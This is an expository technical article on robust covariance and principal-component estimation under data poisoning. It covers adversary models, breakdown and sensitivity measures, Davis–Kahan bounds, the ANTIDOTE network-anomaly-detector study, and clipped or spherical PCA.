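# Robust covariance and principal-component estimation under data poisoning

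## The poisoning problem and how damage is measured

A covariance matrix summarises how data spread around their mean. For n data points, each a list of p measurements, the entry in row j and column k of the covariance matrix Σ is the average, over the points, of the product of the jth and kth measurements after each measurement's mean has been subtracted. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual measurements. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two measurements tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The matrix also gives the variance along any direction. For a direction v of length one, that variance is vᵀΣv, the dot product of v and Σv.

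The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions that multiplication by Σ stretches without turning. The factor by which it stretches each one is the eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the data along that direction. A covariance matrix has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, they are the principal components of the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the first d components and describes each point by its d coordinates along them. These components span a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat called the principal subspace. How well the data determine this subspace depends on the eigenvalue gap, the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. If the gap is zero, the data vary equally along the last direction kept and the first one dropped, so either could be kept.

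The ordinary estimate of Σ is an average of products, so a point at distance t from the centre contributes about t²/n to it, which can be arbitrarily large. Statisticians have worried about accidental outliers for this reason since the 1960s. In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters a small part of a data set to change what others compute from it.

This harms anomaly detection. A common detector measures how far each point lies from the centre relative to the spread in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance), which requires the inverse of the estimated covariance. Outliers inflate the estimate and so make themselves look ordinary, which statisticians call masking. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, show masking in data on 59 Italian wines. A robust estimate exposes eight outliers and puts the correlation between malic acid and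 proline at 0.10. The ordinary estimate, distorted by the outliers, puts it at −0.37, and the distances based on it suggest only three mild outliers. Principal directions are also used to filter training data for neural networks. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Lecture 15*, the notes of an MIT class on robust statistics, describe a defence called spectral signatures. It takes the network's internal representation of each training example, computes the leading principal directions, and flags examples that lie unusually far out along them. They add that the defence fails when the attacker's examples distort the representation itself, because clean and poisoned points then no longer separate.

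### What the adversary may do

The replacement adversary is the standard strong attacker in this literature. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define it under the name "strong contamination". The adversary inspects n independent points drawn from a clean distribution, removes up to εn of them, and puts arbitrary points in their place. The estimator receives the resulting n points, with the replacements unmarked. Bahng and Zhang add that the adversary knows the algorithm and has unlimited computing power. They recommend the model for data poisoning because an attacker may well be able to read a training set before inserting points into it.

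The poisoned fraction ε must be below one half. An adversary who controls half the points can replace half of a sample from distribution A with draws from B. The result looks exactly like a sample from B with half its points replaced by draws from A, so no algorithm can tell whether the clean data came from A or B.

Peter Huber's older model gives the attacker much less. In Huber contamination every data point comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)F + εN, where F is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary fixes N without seeing the data, cannot pick which clean points disappear, and does not even control the exact number of poisoned points, which varies by chance around εn. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe an attacker of middling strength, who is equally blind to the sample but may change the clean distribution by ε in total variation,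 that is, may take probability away from some regions as well as add it to others. (Names vary: Bahng and Zhang use "Huber contamination" as a synonym for the replacement model, although they list the mixture separately as the weakest one.)

An estimator that withstands the replacement adversary at a fraction of 2ε also withstands blind attackers in the mixture model, where each point is independently poisoned with probability ε, except in rare samples. Bahng and Zhang note that the number of poisoned points in the mixture exceeds 2εn only with a probability that shrinks exponentially in εn.

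### A running example

We compare estimators on a small example. The clean data come from N(0, diag(4, 1)), a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first principal component is therefore the first axis, and the eigenvalue gap is 3. The adversary's natural aim is to make the second axis look like the direction of greatest variance. It mixes in a fraction ε of poison, half at (0, t) and half at (0, −t), which keeps the mean at zero and changes only the spread. The adversary can choose any distance t. It sends t to infinity against an estimator with no defence, and sets t just inside the cutoff against one that discards far points.

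This example uses Huber contamination, which keeps the formulas short because the surviving clean points are a random selection. At ε = 0.1 they contribute a variance of 3.6 along the first axis and 0.9 along the second, so the poison must overcome a lead of 2.7. A replacement adversary can also choose which clean points to remove. If it deletes the tenth of the points farthest out along the first axis (those beyond ±3.29), the survivors contribute only 2.24 along that axis and still 0.9 along the second. This cuts the lead to 1.34, about half its previous value, before any poison is added. The damage the mixture does in this example is therefore a lower bound on what the replacement adversary can do.

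### Shift and error

Let X be the clean data set, Y the poisoned one, and T the estimator. The error is the distance from T(Y) to the true covariance Σ. The shift is the distance from T(Y) to T(X), the estimate the same procedure would have given without the attack.

The distance between two matrices is commonly measured in the operator norm or the Frobenius norm. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For the difference of two covariance matrices, this is the largest gap between their variances in any direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so many small errors add up. If an estimate is off by 0.1 in each of 100 variances and correct elsewhere, its error is 0.1 in operator norm and 1 in Frobenius norm.

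Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, use the median to show how much shift and error can differ. Given n draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the median misses the true centre by an amount of order 1/√n even without poison, because the sample is finite. If the adversary moves one point from below the median to far above it, the median moves to the next data point on its right. Neighbouring points near the centre of the sample are only about 2.5/n apart, so with n = 10,000 the shift is about 0.00025, fifty times smaller than the typical error of about 0.0125.

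The usual robustness theorems cannot show this, because they bound only the error. By the triangle inequality, bounds on the errors of T(X) and T(Y) imply only that the shift is at most their sum, which for the median is of order 1/√n. The same inequality shows that an estimator with a small shift and a small error on clean data has a small error on poisoned data. The shift also separates the attacker's effect from the sampling error that would have occurred anyway.

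A small shift alone does not make an estimator useful, since one that ignores the data and always returns the identity matrix has a shift of zero. Any accurate estimator must have some minimum shift, as Iverson and colleagues prove for Gaussian means. Part of that minimum arises even without an adversary. Replacing a random fraction ε of the points with fresh draws from the same clean distribution still moves the ordinary average in p dimensions by an amount of order √(εp/n).

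### Breakdown

The oldest measure of damage asks how much poison makes an estimate useless. For an estimate of location, such as a mean or a median, useless means arbitrarily far away. A covariance estimate C can fail at either end of its range of eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₚ, and Hubert and colleagues cover both ends with logarithms:

$$\varepsilon^*(C;X)=\frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{m:\ \sup_{Y}\ \max_i\ \big|\log\lambda_i(C(Y))-\log\lambda_i(C(X))\big|=\infty\Big\}$$

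Here Y runs over all data sets that the adversary can make by replacing m points of X. The expression becomes infinite if the largest eigenvalue can grow without limit (explosion) or if the smallest can come arbitrarily close to zero (implosion). Implosion is a problem because the Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of the matrix, and a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. As the smallest eigenvalue shrinks, ordinary points that lie slightly away from the center in the corresponding direction look like extreme outliers.

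Explosion and implosion can require very different amounts of poisoned data. One distant point explodes the sample covariance, whereas its implosion point is (n − p)/n, close to 1, according to *Cellwise Outliers* (2026). The sample covariance has a zero eigenvalue only when all the data lie in one flat of dimension p − 1. Any p points lie in such a flat, just as any two points in the plane lie on a line, so the adversary can leave p points unchanged but must move the other n − p into the flat they define. These counts assume that the adversary corrupts whole data points, and an adversary who can alter single entries in many rows needs to change far less of the data.

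Conventions differ on how to count poisoned points. *Breakdown points of penalized and hybrid M-estimators of covariance* (2020) lets the adversary add m points to the n clean ones, defines the poisoned fraction as m/(n + m), and also counts it as breakdown if the estimate ceases to exist. A procedure that fails after n added points has a breakdown point of one half here. Breakdown points under this convention are usually close to those computed when the adversary replaces clean points, but the formulas are not identical.

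Breakdown needs a different definition for a principal subspace, which can rotate but cannot explode or implode. *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* (Han, Kim and Jung, 2025) measures the rotation with principal angles. The smallest principal angle between two d-dimensional subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, up to the dth and largest. Breakdown occurs when the adversary can push the largest angle to 90°, so that the poisoned subspace contains some direction perpendicular to the whole clean subspace. Strong breakdown requires the smallest angle to reach 90°, which makes every direction in one subspace perpendicular to every direction in the other. For example, if the clean subspace in four dimensions is spanned by the first and second axes, and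 the poisoned one by the first and third, the estimate has broken down, but not strongly, because it still contains the first axis. Strong breakdown is possible only if d is at most p/2, since larger subspaces always share a line. In the running example the principal subspace is a line in the plane, so there is only one angle, and both kinds of breakdown occur when the poison turns the estimate from the first axis onto the second.

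### Damage short of breakdown

An estimated subspace can turn by 80°, and so be of poor quality, without having formally broken down. Han and colleagues give this as their reason for proving separate bounds on the angle. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) addresses the same problem for one-dimensional estimates with two definitions. The threshold breakdown point at η is the smallest fraction m/n of replaced points that can move the estimate by η or more from its clean value. As η goes to infinity, it becomes the classical breakdown point. The m-sensitivity is the inverse quantity, the largest shift that m replaced points can cause. Plotted against m/n, it shows how the worst possible damage grows as more points are replaced, and for large samples it approaches the maxbias curve of robust statistics.

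Estimates of scale, the one-dimensional relatives of covariance, show what this adds. Suppose that the data centre on zero. A large family of estimates σ̂ solves an equation in which a score χ, which grows with the size of its argument, must sum to zero over the data: Σ χ(xᵢ/σ̂) = 0. To raise the estimate by η, the adversary does best to take the m points nearest zero and send them to infinity. Ke and Avella Medina prove that this succeeds exactly when

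$$\sum_{i>m}\chi\!\left(\frac{|x|_{(i)}}{\hat\sigma+\eta}\right)+m\,\chi(\infty)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where |x|₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ |x|₍ₙ₎ are the absolute values in increasing order. The first term is the score of the surviving points at the higher scale, and the second is the pull of the poison. A mirror-image condition covers the downward attack, which takes the m largest points and sets them to zero.

Two members of the family make a good comparison. One is the median of the absolute values, whose score is +1 for points outside σ̂ and −1 for points inside. Under attack it simply moves to another quantile: a poisoned fraction ε carries it from the clean data's 50% quantile to their 50% + ε quantile. The other is Huber's scale estimate, whose score squares the ratio x/σ̂, caps the square at δ², and subtracts a constant b so that the answer comes out right for Gaussian data. With δ = 1.345, b is 0.71. As η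 grows, each clean point's score sinks to −b while each poisoned point keeps pulling with δ² − b. The pulls balance at a poisoned fraction of b/δ², or 39%, which is this estimate's breakdown point. The median's is 50%. Solving the condition above for a large standard Gaussian sample gives the largest increase that a replacement adversary can force, in per cent of the clean estimate:

| Poisoned fraction ε | Median of absolute values | Huber's scale estimate (δ = 1.345) |
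|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 12 | 12 |
| 10% | 25 | 27 |
| 25% | 71 | 94 |
| 35% | 113 | 256 |
| 40% | 144 | no limit |

The median has a much higher breakdown point than Huber's estimator, but the two are nearly indistinguishable at the small poison fractions a realistic attacker might reach. At 10% poison, far below either breakdown point, both estimates have moved by about a quarter. The curves also give threshold breakdown points, the fractions of poison needed to move an estimate by a given amount. Doubling the estimate takes 32% poison for the median and 26% for Huber's estimator.

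Much smaller shifts can matter when a decision depends on the estimate. Ke and Avella Medina reanalyse a trial of calcium against high blood pressure in 21 men, 10 on calcium and 11 on placebo, using robust estimates of each group's centre. Although the classical breakdown point of the comparison is one half, replacing one observation is enough to turn a non-significant effect into a significant one in a one-sided test at the 5% level. At the 0.1% level, one replacement is not enough. Their results concern single numbers, and they leave multivariate location and scatter to future work. The definitions extend to matrices if a matrix norm replaces the absolute value, but this does not give exact formulas like the one above.

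### Lipschitz bounds and the influence function

For a matrix estimate one therefore usually settles for an upper bound on the sensitivity curve, and the most useful shape for it is a straight line through zero. Let d(X, Y) be the number of points in which two data sets of size n differ. A Lipschitz bound over data sets states that

‖T(Y) − T(X)‖ ≤ L · d(X, Y)/n  whenever d(X, Y)/n ≤ ε₀,

for every Y, however extreme its poisoned points. The constant L is the price of each unit of poison, and ε₀ marks how far the guarantee reaches. In the table, the median of absolute values satisfies such a bound with L equal to 3.6 times the clean estimate up to ε₀ = 40%. No constant serves all the way to 50%, where the curve goes to infinity.

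The more familiar kind of Lipschitz bound, used in machine learning for example, limits how much an output changes when a single input moves slightly. Neither this bound nor a Lipschitz bound over data sets implies the other. The average is smooth in each data point, since moving one point by a distance t moves the average by t/n. But it has no Lipschitz bound over data sets, because a replaced point may move any distance. The fraction of points that exceed 1 is not continuous in each point, because it jumps when a point crosses 1. It still satisfies the bound over data sets with L = 1, because replacing m points changes it by at most m/n.

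A high breakdown point does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound either. Suppose 501 of 1,001 data points sit at −1 and the other 500 at +1. The median is −1, but moving one point from −1 to +1 moves the median to +1. The next several hundred poisoned points can add no further damage, and sending the median to infinity still takes about half the data. The median jumps because the clean data have no points between −1 and +1. Every Lipschitz bound therefore requires a condition on the clean data that rules out such cases. For principal subspaces, the condition concerns the eigenvalue gap. Han and colleagues prove such a bound for PCA after clipping, with a constant inversely proportional to the gap.

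The slope of the damage at zero poison has a name of its own, the influence function. Hubert and colleagues define it for a distribution F in place of a finite sample. Mix into F a fraction ε of poison concentrated at a single point x, which Δₓ denotes, and take the limit of the shift per unit of poison:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

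For data centred on zero with true variance σ², the influence function of the variance is x² − σ², which grows without limit as the poisoned point x moves away from zero. The influence function of the median absolute value takes only two values, one for points whose absolute value is below the median and its negative for points above it, so no location gives the attacker unusual leverage.

This definition uses Huber's mixture, but an adversary who can replace points can do more damage. Inserting a point at x adds IF(x) and deleting a clean point at z subtracts IF(z), so each replacement contributes IF(x) − IF(z). On Gaussian data, the median of absolute values rises by about 1.17% of its value for each 1% of poison mixed in, and by 2.33% when the adversary may also delete the points nearest zero. For Huber's scale estimate, the figures are 1.42% and 2.34%. The initial slopes under replacement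 are almost equal, even though Huber's estimate fails at 39% poison and the median of absolute values at 50%.

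## The ordinary sample covariance and principal component analysis

The ordinary sample covariance has the lowest breakdown point that any estimator can have. Suppose the adversary replaces one of n data points. Pick any direction v of length one, and let m and s² be the mean and variance of the other n − 1 points along it. If the new point lies at position t along v, the variance of all n points in that direction is

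$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,s^2+\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,(t-m)^2 .$$

If an adversary replaces one point with another at distance t from the rest of the data, the new point's contribution to the sample covariance grows without limit as t does. One point can therefore make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, so the breakdown point is 1/n. Subtracting the sample mean does not prevent this, because the far point moves the mean only about t/n towards itself. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017) note in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that the breakdown point is 1/(n + 1) if the adversary adds a point instead of replacing one.

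Replacing one point cannot produce an arbitrary covariance matrix, because it adds variance along only one direction and elsewhere removes only what the deleted point contributed. But the adversary chooses that direction, which is enough to control the first principal component. Han and colleagues prove that a d-dimensional principal subspace therefore also breaks down at a contamination fraction of 1/n, and that strong breakdown requires d/n.

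An adversary can cause strong breakdown with d points by placing them far away along d directions perpendicular to the clean subspace, so that the top d components align with those directions. Fewer than d points are not enough, at least when the centre is known. Suppose the adversary replaces k < d points. The clean subspace has d dimensions, so it contains a direction v perpendicular to all k deleted points, and the variance along v is still at least λ_d, the smallest eigenvalue kept. The poisoned subspace likewise contains a direction w perpendicular to all k inserted points. If the poisoned subspace were entirely perpendicular to the clean one, as strong breakdown requires, the variance along w would be at most λ_{d+1}. PCA would then have kept w and dropped v despite v's greater variance, which is impossible.

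### How far out the poison must lie

In the running example, the poison at (0, t) and (0, −t) is meant to make the second axis the top component. Ignoring sampling fluctuations, the variance along the first axis is now 4(1 − ε) and the variance along the second is (1 − ε) + εt². The second is larger when

$$t>\sqrt{\frac{3(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}} .$$

With n = 1,000 and one poisoned point, ε is 0.001 and the required distance is √2997, or about 55. (A single point also moves the mean because no other point balances it, but this only increases the distance from 54.74 to 54.77.) With ten points, ε is 0.01 and the distance is √297, or about 17. With a hundred points, it is about 5.2.

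The last case is the hardest to notice. A point 55 units out is an obvious error, and so are ten points 17 units out, but about 1% of the clean points lie at least 5.2 from the centre because the clean data spread widely along the first axis. A replacement adversary can place its hundred points even closer, at a distance of 3.7, if it makes room for them by deleting the clean points farthest out along the first axis, which about halves that axis's lead in variance.

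### Data of bounded size

The breakdown point is 1/n because the adversary can place a point at any distance. Suppose instead that every point, clean or poisoned, lies within a distance R of a known centre, which we take to be zero. The covariance is then C(X) = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and replacing a fraction ε of the points shifts it by at most εR² in operator norm.

To prove this, let the adversary replace the points xᵢ by yᵢ for i in a set S of εn indices. All other terms cancel in the difference, so for any unit vector v

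$$v^\top\big(C(Y)-C(X)\big)v=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\Big[(v^\top y_i)^2-(v^\top x_i)^2\Big].$$

Both squares lie between 0 and R², so each bracket lies between −R² and R². There are εn brackets, so their sum divided by n lies between −εR² and εR². The difference of two covariance matrices is symmetric, and the operator norm of a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of this expression over all unit vectors v, so the norm is at most εR². The bound is attained when the deleted points sit at the centre and the adversary puts all the replacements at the same point on the boundary.

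This is a Lipschitz bound with L = R², valid at every poisoned fraction. It needs no assumption about the shape of the clean distribution, but it requires the poisoned points, like the clean ones, to lie within radius R. The ordinary sample covariance does not enforce this limit, but an analyst can do so by pulling points outside radius R in to that radius before averaging.

If the analyst re-estimates the mean from the poisoned data, the constant rises from 1 to 4. The variance along v is half the average squared difference between two points, taken over all ordered pairs. Replacing εn points alters at most a fraction 2ε of the pairs, and no squared difference can exceed 4R², so the variance changes by at most 4εR². The worst case nearly reaches this bound. If all the clean points sit at one end of a diameter along v and the adversary moves a fraction ε to the other end, the variance rises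 from zero to 4ε(1 − ε)R².

### From the covariance to its principal components

A bound on the covariance does not by itself limit how far the principal subspace turns. The Davis–Kahan theorem supplies the missing step. Let C be the clean covariance, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₚ, let Ĉ be the poisoned one, and let Θ be the largest principal angle between their d-dimensional principal subspaces. In the form given in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025), the theorem states that, if λ_d is greater than λ_{d+1},

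$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{2\,\|\hat C-C\|}{\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1}} .$$

The original Davis–Kahan theorem (1970) assumes a gap between eigenvalues of C and eigenvalues of Ĉ. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) replaces this with a condition on the eigenvalues of C alone. This suits the poisoning problem, because the adversary controls the eigenvalues of Ĉ but not those of C.

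For a single component the proof is short. Let u be the clean top component, û the poisoned one, θ the angle between them, and E = Ĉ − C. The clean variance along û is at most λ₁cos²θ + λ₂sin²θ, which falls short of λ₁ by at least (λ₁ − λ₂)sin²θ. In the poisoned data, û has at least as much variance as u, so E must have made up the difference:

$$(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sin^2\theta\ \le\ \hat u^\top E\,\hat u-u^\top E\,u\ \le\ 2\,\|E\|\sin\theta .$$

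The last step holds because the matrix ûûᵀ − uuᵀ has only two nonzero eigenvalues, sin θ and −sin θ. Dividing by (λ₁ − λ₂)sin θ gives the theorem.

Together, the two results imply that poison of bounded size causes a rotation Θ satisfying sin Θ ≤ 2εR²/(λ_d − λ_{d+1}), the bound that Han and colleagues prove for clipped data. In the running example, the farthest of 1,000 clean points typically lies about 7 from the centre, so we set R = 7. The table compares the bound with the largest rotation that poison mixed in within that distance can cause. The adversary causes the most rotation by placing its points on a diagonal, roughly 50° from the first axis when ε is small, because points on the second axis cause no rotation until they add enough variance to make that axis the leading component. The largest rotation θ then satisfies sin 2θ = εR²/(3(1 − ε)), when the right-hand side is below 1.

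| Poisoned fraction ε | Largest rotation from poison within distance 7 | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7° | 19° |
| 2% | 9.7° | 41° |
| 3% | 15° | 79° |
| 5% | 30° | none |
| 6% | 90° | none |

At small poisoning fractions ε, the guaranteed error bound is about four times the actual error, partly because the bound also covers a replacement adversary, who deletes clean points as well as adding poisoned ones. The actual error does not stay proportional to ε. It reaches 45° at ε = 5.8%, where it jumps to 90° because the poison has overcome the first axis's entire variance advantage.

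### Why a small gap makes components fragile

The Davis–Kahan bound divides the change in the covariance by the eigenvalue gap, so the same change can have little effect on the principal components of one data set and a large effect on those of another. For example, 1,000 clean points might have sample variances of 1.01 and 1.00 along the two axes and no correlation, which gives a gap of 0.01. If an adversary replaces a point at the centre with one on the second axis at distance t, the second variance increases by t²/1000. Once t exceeds about 3.16, the second axis has the greater variance and the first principal component turns by 90°.

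The poisoned point is not unusual. If the data are Gaussian, about seven of the thousand clean points lie at least as far out. The covariance has moved by only 0.01 in operator norm, about 1% of its size. In the running example, where the gap is 3, a shift of 0.01 can turn the first component by at most 0.4°.

A better estimate of the covariance cannot fully remove this fragility. Moving half the gap from the larger variance to the smaller one makes them equal, and any further change reverses their order. With 1,000 Gaussian points, the sampling error of each variance is about 0.045 here, several times the gap, so a fresh clean sample could easily have given a different first component. The analyst can, however, choose how many components to keep so that a large gap in variance separates them from the rest. For example, if a third measurement has variance 0.1 and is uncorrelated with the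 others, the first component remains fragile, but the gap between the second and third variances is 0.9, and a shift of 0.01 in the covariance turns the plane spanned by the first two components by at most 1.3°.

### The ANTIDOTE study

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) gave an early demonstration of such an attack on a practical system, a published method for detecting unusual surges of traffic in backbone networks. The paper used data recorded over six months in 2004 on Abilene, the Internet2 research backbone in the United States. Each row of the data matrix holds the traffic on each of 54 links during a five-minute interval, so a week has 2,016 rows. The detector treats the subspace spanned by four principal components, which capture most of the variance, as normal traffic. It raises an alarm when the part of a new row perpendicular to this subspace is too long. Operators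 would retrain such a detector every week because traffic patterns drift.

The attacker in the study wants to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the alarm. In the week before, while the detector is collecting training data, the attacker sends extra, uneven traffic along the route that the flood will take. This raises the variance along that route and turns the principal subspace towards it. The detector checks the squared length of the part of the traffic perpendicular to the subspace. A flood perpendicular to the subspace contributes its full squared length, but if the subspace has turned to within 30° of the flood's direction, the contribution falls to a quarter of that.

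Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one poisoned week, then simulated floods in the following week on each of the network's 144 routes in every five-minute interval. They chose two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector worked especially well, detecting 96.3% of the floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic on the link it controlled cut detection to 72% by adding enough traffic to raise the average load on the affected links by 10%. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network, including its future traffic, cut detection to 62% with the same amount, and to below 10% with about 30% extra traffic. The study includes this attacker as a limiting case, since nobody could have such knowledge. An attacker who added traffic at random, without observing anything, did the least damage.

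These percentages measure traffic volume, so they are not values of ε. The attacker may change many of the 2,016 rows by a moderate amount each, whereas a replacement adversary can change a few rows by any amount. This attacker is therefore closer to one whose total change to the data is capped.

The team also spread the poison over several weeks, so that each retraining made the next week's extra traffic look more normal. When the load on the targeted links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Doing the same damage in a single week took an increase of about 18%. The team used synthetic traffic for this test because the real traffic changed too much between weeks for the PCA detector to work consistently, even without an attack.

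Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the variance with a measure of spread that distant points barely affect. It looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation (the median distance of the data from their median). No efficient method finds these directions exactly, so the team used an approximate grid search called PCA-GRID. The original alarm threshold assumed Gaussian residuals and greatly underestimated the spread of the residuals that the new subspace left, so they replaced it with one based on a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, fitted using medians.

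Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation by one of the team, compares the two detectors over all possible alarm thresholds. Without poison they perform about equally well overall. With 10% extra traffic from poisoning, the trade-off between detections and false alarms becomes much worse for the PCA detector but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. The dissertation also shows that, even without poison, PCA detected floods poorly on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, because these routes dominated the variance so strongly that the normal subspace nearly contained them. ANTIDOTE had no comparable weakness. All the attacks in the study aimed to inflate the variance, so the comparison does not show how well ANTIDOTE would resist an attacker who adapted to its use of the median absolute deviation.

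### What followed

The ANTIDOTE study now serves mainly as a historical case, which Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) retell in a book chapter, *Integrity Attack Case Study*. Later research went in two directions. One extended poisoning to other kinds of learning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that earlier work, including the ANTIDOTE study, had covered only simple anomaly detectors, and it studies a widely used type of classifier instead. The other used proofs instead of measuring the damage. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on how effective poisoning can be against a detector that compares new data with a running centre, depending on how much of the data the attacker controls.

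*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact condition under which a clean subspace can be recovered. Suppose n clean points lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace through the origin, and the adversary adds n₁ points anywhere. Let M be the largest number of clean points that share a subspace of dimension k − 1. If n₁ + M < n, an algorithm can recover the clean subspace with certainty. Otherwise, there is an adversary against whom no algorithm succeeds more than half the time.

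If 1,000 clean points lie on a plane and 600 of them lie on a single line, an adversary can add 400 points to create a second plane through that line that also contains 1,000 points. No method can then tell from the data which plane is the original. If no line through the origin contains more than one clean point, the plane can still be recovered after the adversary adds up to 998 points. Ordinary PCA returns the wrong plane after the addition of a single distant point off the plane.

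The recovery algorithm searches for n points that lie in a common k-dimensional subspace. Checking every set of n points is impractical for large data sets, so Liu and colleagues also built a faster version. They also extend the condition to noisy data, where recovery is possible only if every wrong subspace fits even its best n − n₁ clean points worse than the true subspace fits all n.

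## Clipping the data: winsorized and spherical principal components

The bound εR² on the shift of the sample covariance requires points of bounded size, and winsorizing, or clipping, enforces this. The analyst chooses a centre and a radius r, leaves every point within r of the centre where it is, and pulls each point farther out back towards the centre until its distance is exactly r. With the centre at zero, the clipped point is

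$$x^{(r)}=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } \|x\|\le r\\[2pt] r\,x/\|x\| & \text{if } \|x\|>r\end{cases}$$

Winsorized PCA is ordinary PCA on the clipped points. A poisoned point a million units out has the same effect as one at distance r in the same direction.

A smaller radius r clips more points. Once r is smaller than the distance of the nearest point, every point is on the sphere of radius r, and shrinking r further changes only the scale. Apart from scale, the result is the same as dividing each point by its length, which keeps only its direction. Statisticians call the resulting unit vector the spatial sign of the point, the covariance of these vectors the spatial sign covariance matrix S, and PCA on S spherical PCA. *Spatial Sign based Principal Component Analysis for High Dimensional Data* (2024) gives the influence function of S as uuᵀ − S, where u is the direction of the poisoned point,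 so the influence does not depend on the point's distance.

### Why clipping keeps the principal directions

Clipping elliptical data changes the covariance matrix but not its eigenvectors. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2018), in *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix*, prove this for every rule that rescales each point by a factor depending only on its distance from the centre, if the density of the data decreases steadily outwards.

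The clipped covariance is diagonal in the true principal axes because the distribution is symmetric along each one. In these axes, the density at x depends only on q(x) = Σ xⱼ²/λⱼ and falls as q grows. Reversing the sign of one coordinate changes neither the density nor the length of x, so the product of any two different clipped coordinates averages to zero.

Clipping preserves the order of the variances. Take two axes with λⱼ > λₖ and a point whose jth coordinate is larger in absolute value than its kth. Swapping these coordinates keeps the point's length the same, so clipping rescales the original and swapped points equally. But the swap raises q by (xⱼ² − xₖ²)(1/λₖ − 1/λⱼ), which puts the swapped point where data are scarcer. Pairing all points this way shows that the clipped data have more variance along axis j than along axis k.

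The eigenvalues do change. *The spatial sign covariance matrix and its application for robust correlation estimation* (Dürre, Fried and Vogel, 2016) shows that in two dimensions the eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance are √λ₁ and √λ₂, each divided by √λ₁ + √λ₂. In the running example, variances of 4 and 1 become 2/3 and 1/3, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2. No such formula exists for higher dimensions, but a one-dimensional integral gives the values numerically. *On the eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance matrix* (2015) proves that the relation is one-to-one in any dimension and always brings the eigenvalues closer together.

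After estimating the directions, an analyst can also estimate the variances along them. In *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis*, Leyder, Raymaekers and Verdonck (2024) project the original data onto each estimated direction and square a robust measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.4826. That factor makes the median absolute deviation match the standard deviation for Gaussian data.

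If the data are not elliptically symmetric, clipping can give the wrong principal component even without an adversary. Suppose 10% of the points lie at (±10, 0) and the other 90% at (0, ±2). The variance is 10 along the first axis and 3.6 along the second, so ordinary PCA returns the first axis. The spatial signs have variances 0.1 and 0.9, so spherical PCA returns the second.

Clipping can also turn the principal directions gradually. Suppose half the points lie at (±2, 0), 40% lie at distance 1 from the origin along one diagonal, and 10% lie at distance 2 along the other. The two diagonal groups contribute equal and opposite amounts to the off-diagonal entry of the ordinary covariance, so its top component is the first axis. Spherical PCA rescales every point to distance 1, so the larger diagonal group outweighs the smaller one and the top component lies about 15° from the first axis. More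 clean data would not remove this error, because spherical PCA estimates the rotated direction.

### How far poison can turn the clipped components

For clipped data, Han and colleagues add a second bound on the rotation that improves on the Davis–Kahan bound when ε is small. Write g for the relative gap, the difference between the dth and (d+1)th eigenvalues of the clipped clean covariance, divided by r². For spherical PCA, g is the corresponding gap of the spatial sign covariance. The largest principal angle Θ between the clean and the poisoned subspace then satisfies

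$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{g},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sin\Theta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{g-2\varepsilon}\ \text{ if } \varepsilon<g/4 .$$

The first is the Lipschitz bound from the Davis–Kahan theorem, written in terms of g. The second is sharper wherever it applies, and at small ε it is about half the first. Both hold for any clean data set with a positive gap, elliptical or not, but they limit only the shift from the clean estimate, which may itself be wrong. In the example with points at (±10, 0) and (0, ±2), g is 0.8 for spherical PCA, so the estimate is very stable even though it is on the wrong axis.

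Breakdown requires sin Θ = 1, so the first bound implies that the breakdown point is at least g/2. An adversary can place all its poison far out along the first direction that PCA left out. If the surviving clean points are a random selection, PCA picks that direction over the last one it kept once ε exceeds g/(1 + g). In large samples, the breakdown point lies between g/2 and g/(1 + g), and these bounds differ by at most a factor of two.

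For spherical PCA in the running example, g = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and these limits are 1/6 and 1/4. Mixing in a fraction ε of poison along the second axis leaves a variance of (1 − ε)·2/3 on the first axis and (1 − ε)/3 + ε on the second. These are equal at ε = 1/4, however far out the poison lies, and above that the top component switches to the second axis. A replacement adversary needs only about 16.8% if it deletes the clean points whose directions lie closest to the first axis, so the guarantee of 1/6 is almost exact.

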